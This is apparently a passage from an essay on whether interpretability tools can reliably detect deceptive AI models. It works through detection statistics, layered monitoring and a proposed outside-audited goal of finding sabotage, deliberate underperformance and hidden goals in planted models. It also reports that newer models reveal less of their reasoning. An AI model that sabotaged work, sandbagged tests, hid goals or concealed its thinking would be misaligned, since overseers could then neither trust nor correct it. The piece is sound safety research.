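Suppose that 10 per cent of models like the one under audit are deceptive, and that a tool flags 60 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. An alarm would raise the chance of deception to 57 per cent, which is a strong reason to investigate. Silence from the tool would be much less informative:

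chance of deception after no alarm = (0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 4.5 per cent

That cuts the risk by only about half. If the tool detected 99.9 per cent of deceptive models, a negative result would reduce the risk to about 1 in 8,500. Demonstrating that detection rate with 95 per cent confidence would require testing the tool on about 3,000 deceptive models without a miss.

Nanda's argument is about superintelligent systems and does not rule out Amodei's goal. Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. A tool that detects 60 per cent of problems in today's models would fall far short of that standard but could still count as detecting most of them. Nanda also allowed that AI systems might speed up the research so much that his forecast would no longer hold.

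He wants developers to use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. For example, probes that need little compute could monitor every conversation and trigger a more compute-intensive check when they flag something. A weak layer is useful if it catches what the others miss. If behavioural tests catch 80 per cent of problems, white-box tools catch 60 per cent and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent. If the white-box tools catch only problems that the behavioural tests also catch, the combined miss rate is still 20 per cent.

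Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes a similar approach. It argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Besides interpretability, the argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment.

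The best reply to Nanda is that the other layers may be getting weaker. He considered reading a model's written reasoning an easier early option than interpretability, but Lindsey reported that by December 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had found signs that newer models reveal less of their thinking this way. A reader of Nanda's post added that companies train their public chatbots hard to seem friendly, so what those chatbots write may be more misleading than the output of research models. White-box tools could then become the best layer available even if they never become highly reliable.

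This is a good argument for funding interpretability, but it doesn't solve the problem of proving absence. Another reader also expected written reasoning to become less useful, but preferred safeguards that limit what an AI can do even when nobody knows what it is thinking.

One proposed workaround was to run only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9 per cent of it, they could leave out the rest, along with any mechanism for deception it might contain. Others replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts they address, and that dictionaries can carry unexplained information in the exact strengths of their features. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

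### A goal that outsiders could check

A company can still set a useful goal for "most" problems if it says which problems and how it will count them. A version of Amodei's goal could read:

> By 31 December 2027, our auditors will have examined 600 models that an outside evaluator prepared and we have never seen. Of these, 100 will sabotage their developer's work, 100 will deliberately underperform on tests, and 100 will pursue a goal that they hide from users. The other 300 will be clean. With access to activations, our auditors will correctly describe the fault in at least 60 of the 100 models with each fault, and will report a fault in no more than 8 clean models. They will find at least 30 more faults in total than auditors who have the same resources and the same limit on false reports but use only the best black-box methods. The evaluator will mark all answers and publish the results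 by 31 March 2028, even if we have changed or dropped this goal.

All three problem classes are serious, and a model could hide any of them during ordinary tests. Vulnerability to jailbreaks is not on the list because testers can look for it without access to activations. Each class has its own threshold, so success on an easy class can't make up for failure on a hard one.

An auditor gets one answer per model, unlike the ten guesses allowed in *AuditBench*, and the answer counts as a detection only if it describes the fault correctly. The threshold is 60 out of 100 because an auditor who detects only half of such faults on average would score that high by luck about 3 per cent of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate is above half, which is the usual meaning of "most". Similarly, an auditor with a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would stay within the limit of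 8 false reports about 3 per cent of the time.

These calculations assume that the models are independent trials, so the evaluator should plant 100 different faults in each class instead of making many copies of a few. It should use several training methods and give the clean models the same amount of extra training on harmless material. Six hundred models is a lot, but researchers working on introspection adapters trained hundreds of versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The auditors would almost certainly have to be AI agents. If the evaluator can obtain models with natural faults that their developers have already explained, it should include them as an extra group and report those results separately.

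The comparison with black-box auditors makes this a goal for interpretability, because without it the company could pass by improving its behavioural tests. The black-box group should use the best methods available at the time of the test. If the two groups find 195 and 165 of the 300 faults, and their successes on individual models are unrelated, the gap of 30 is about two and a half times the size of a typical chance difference.

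An outside judge needs independence from the company being judged. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR, an independent evaluator. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In the model goal, the evaluator holds the answers and the company has no veto.

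Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the review begins. Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth cybersecurity incident while assembling material to share with METR. The company has since committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information. In its roadmap, it promises a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access, including who pays the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

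The end of 2027 is the later of the two dates that Amodei's wording allows. The separate date for publication gives the evaluator time to mark the answers and prevents the company from delaying a bad result indefinitely. The evaluator should also run a smaller trial in mid-2027, mainly to check that its clean models are clean and that two markers agree on what counts as a correct description. The final clause covers what happened to OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's roadmap criterion. A company may have good reasons to drop a goal, but the public should still learn how close the company came to meeting it.
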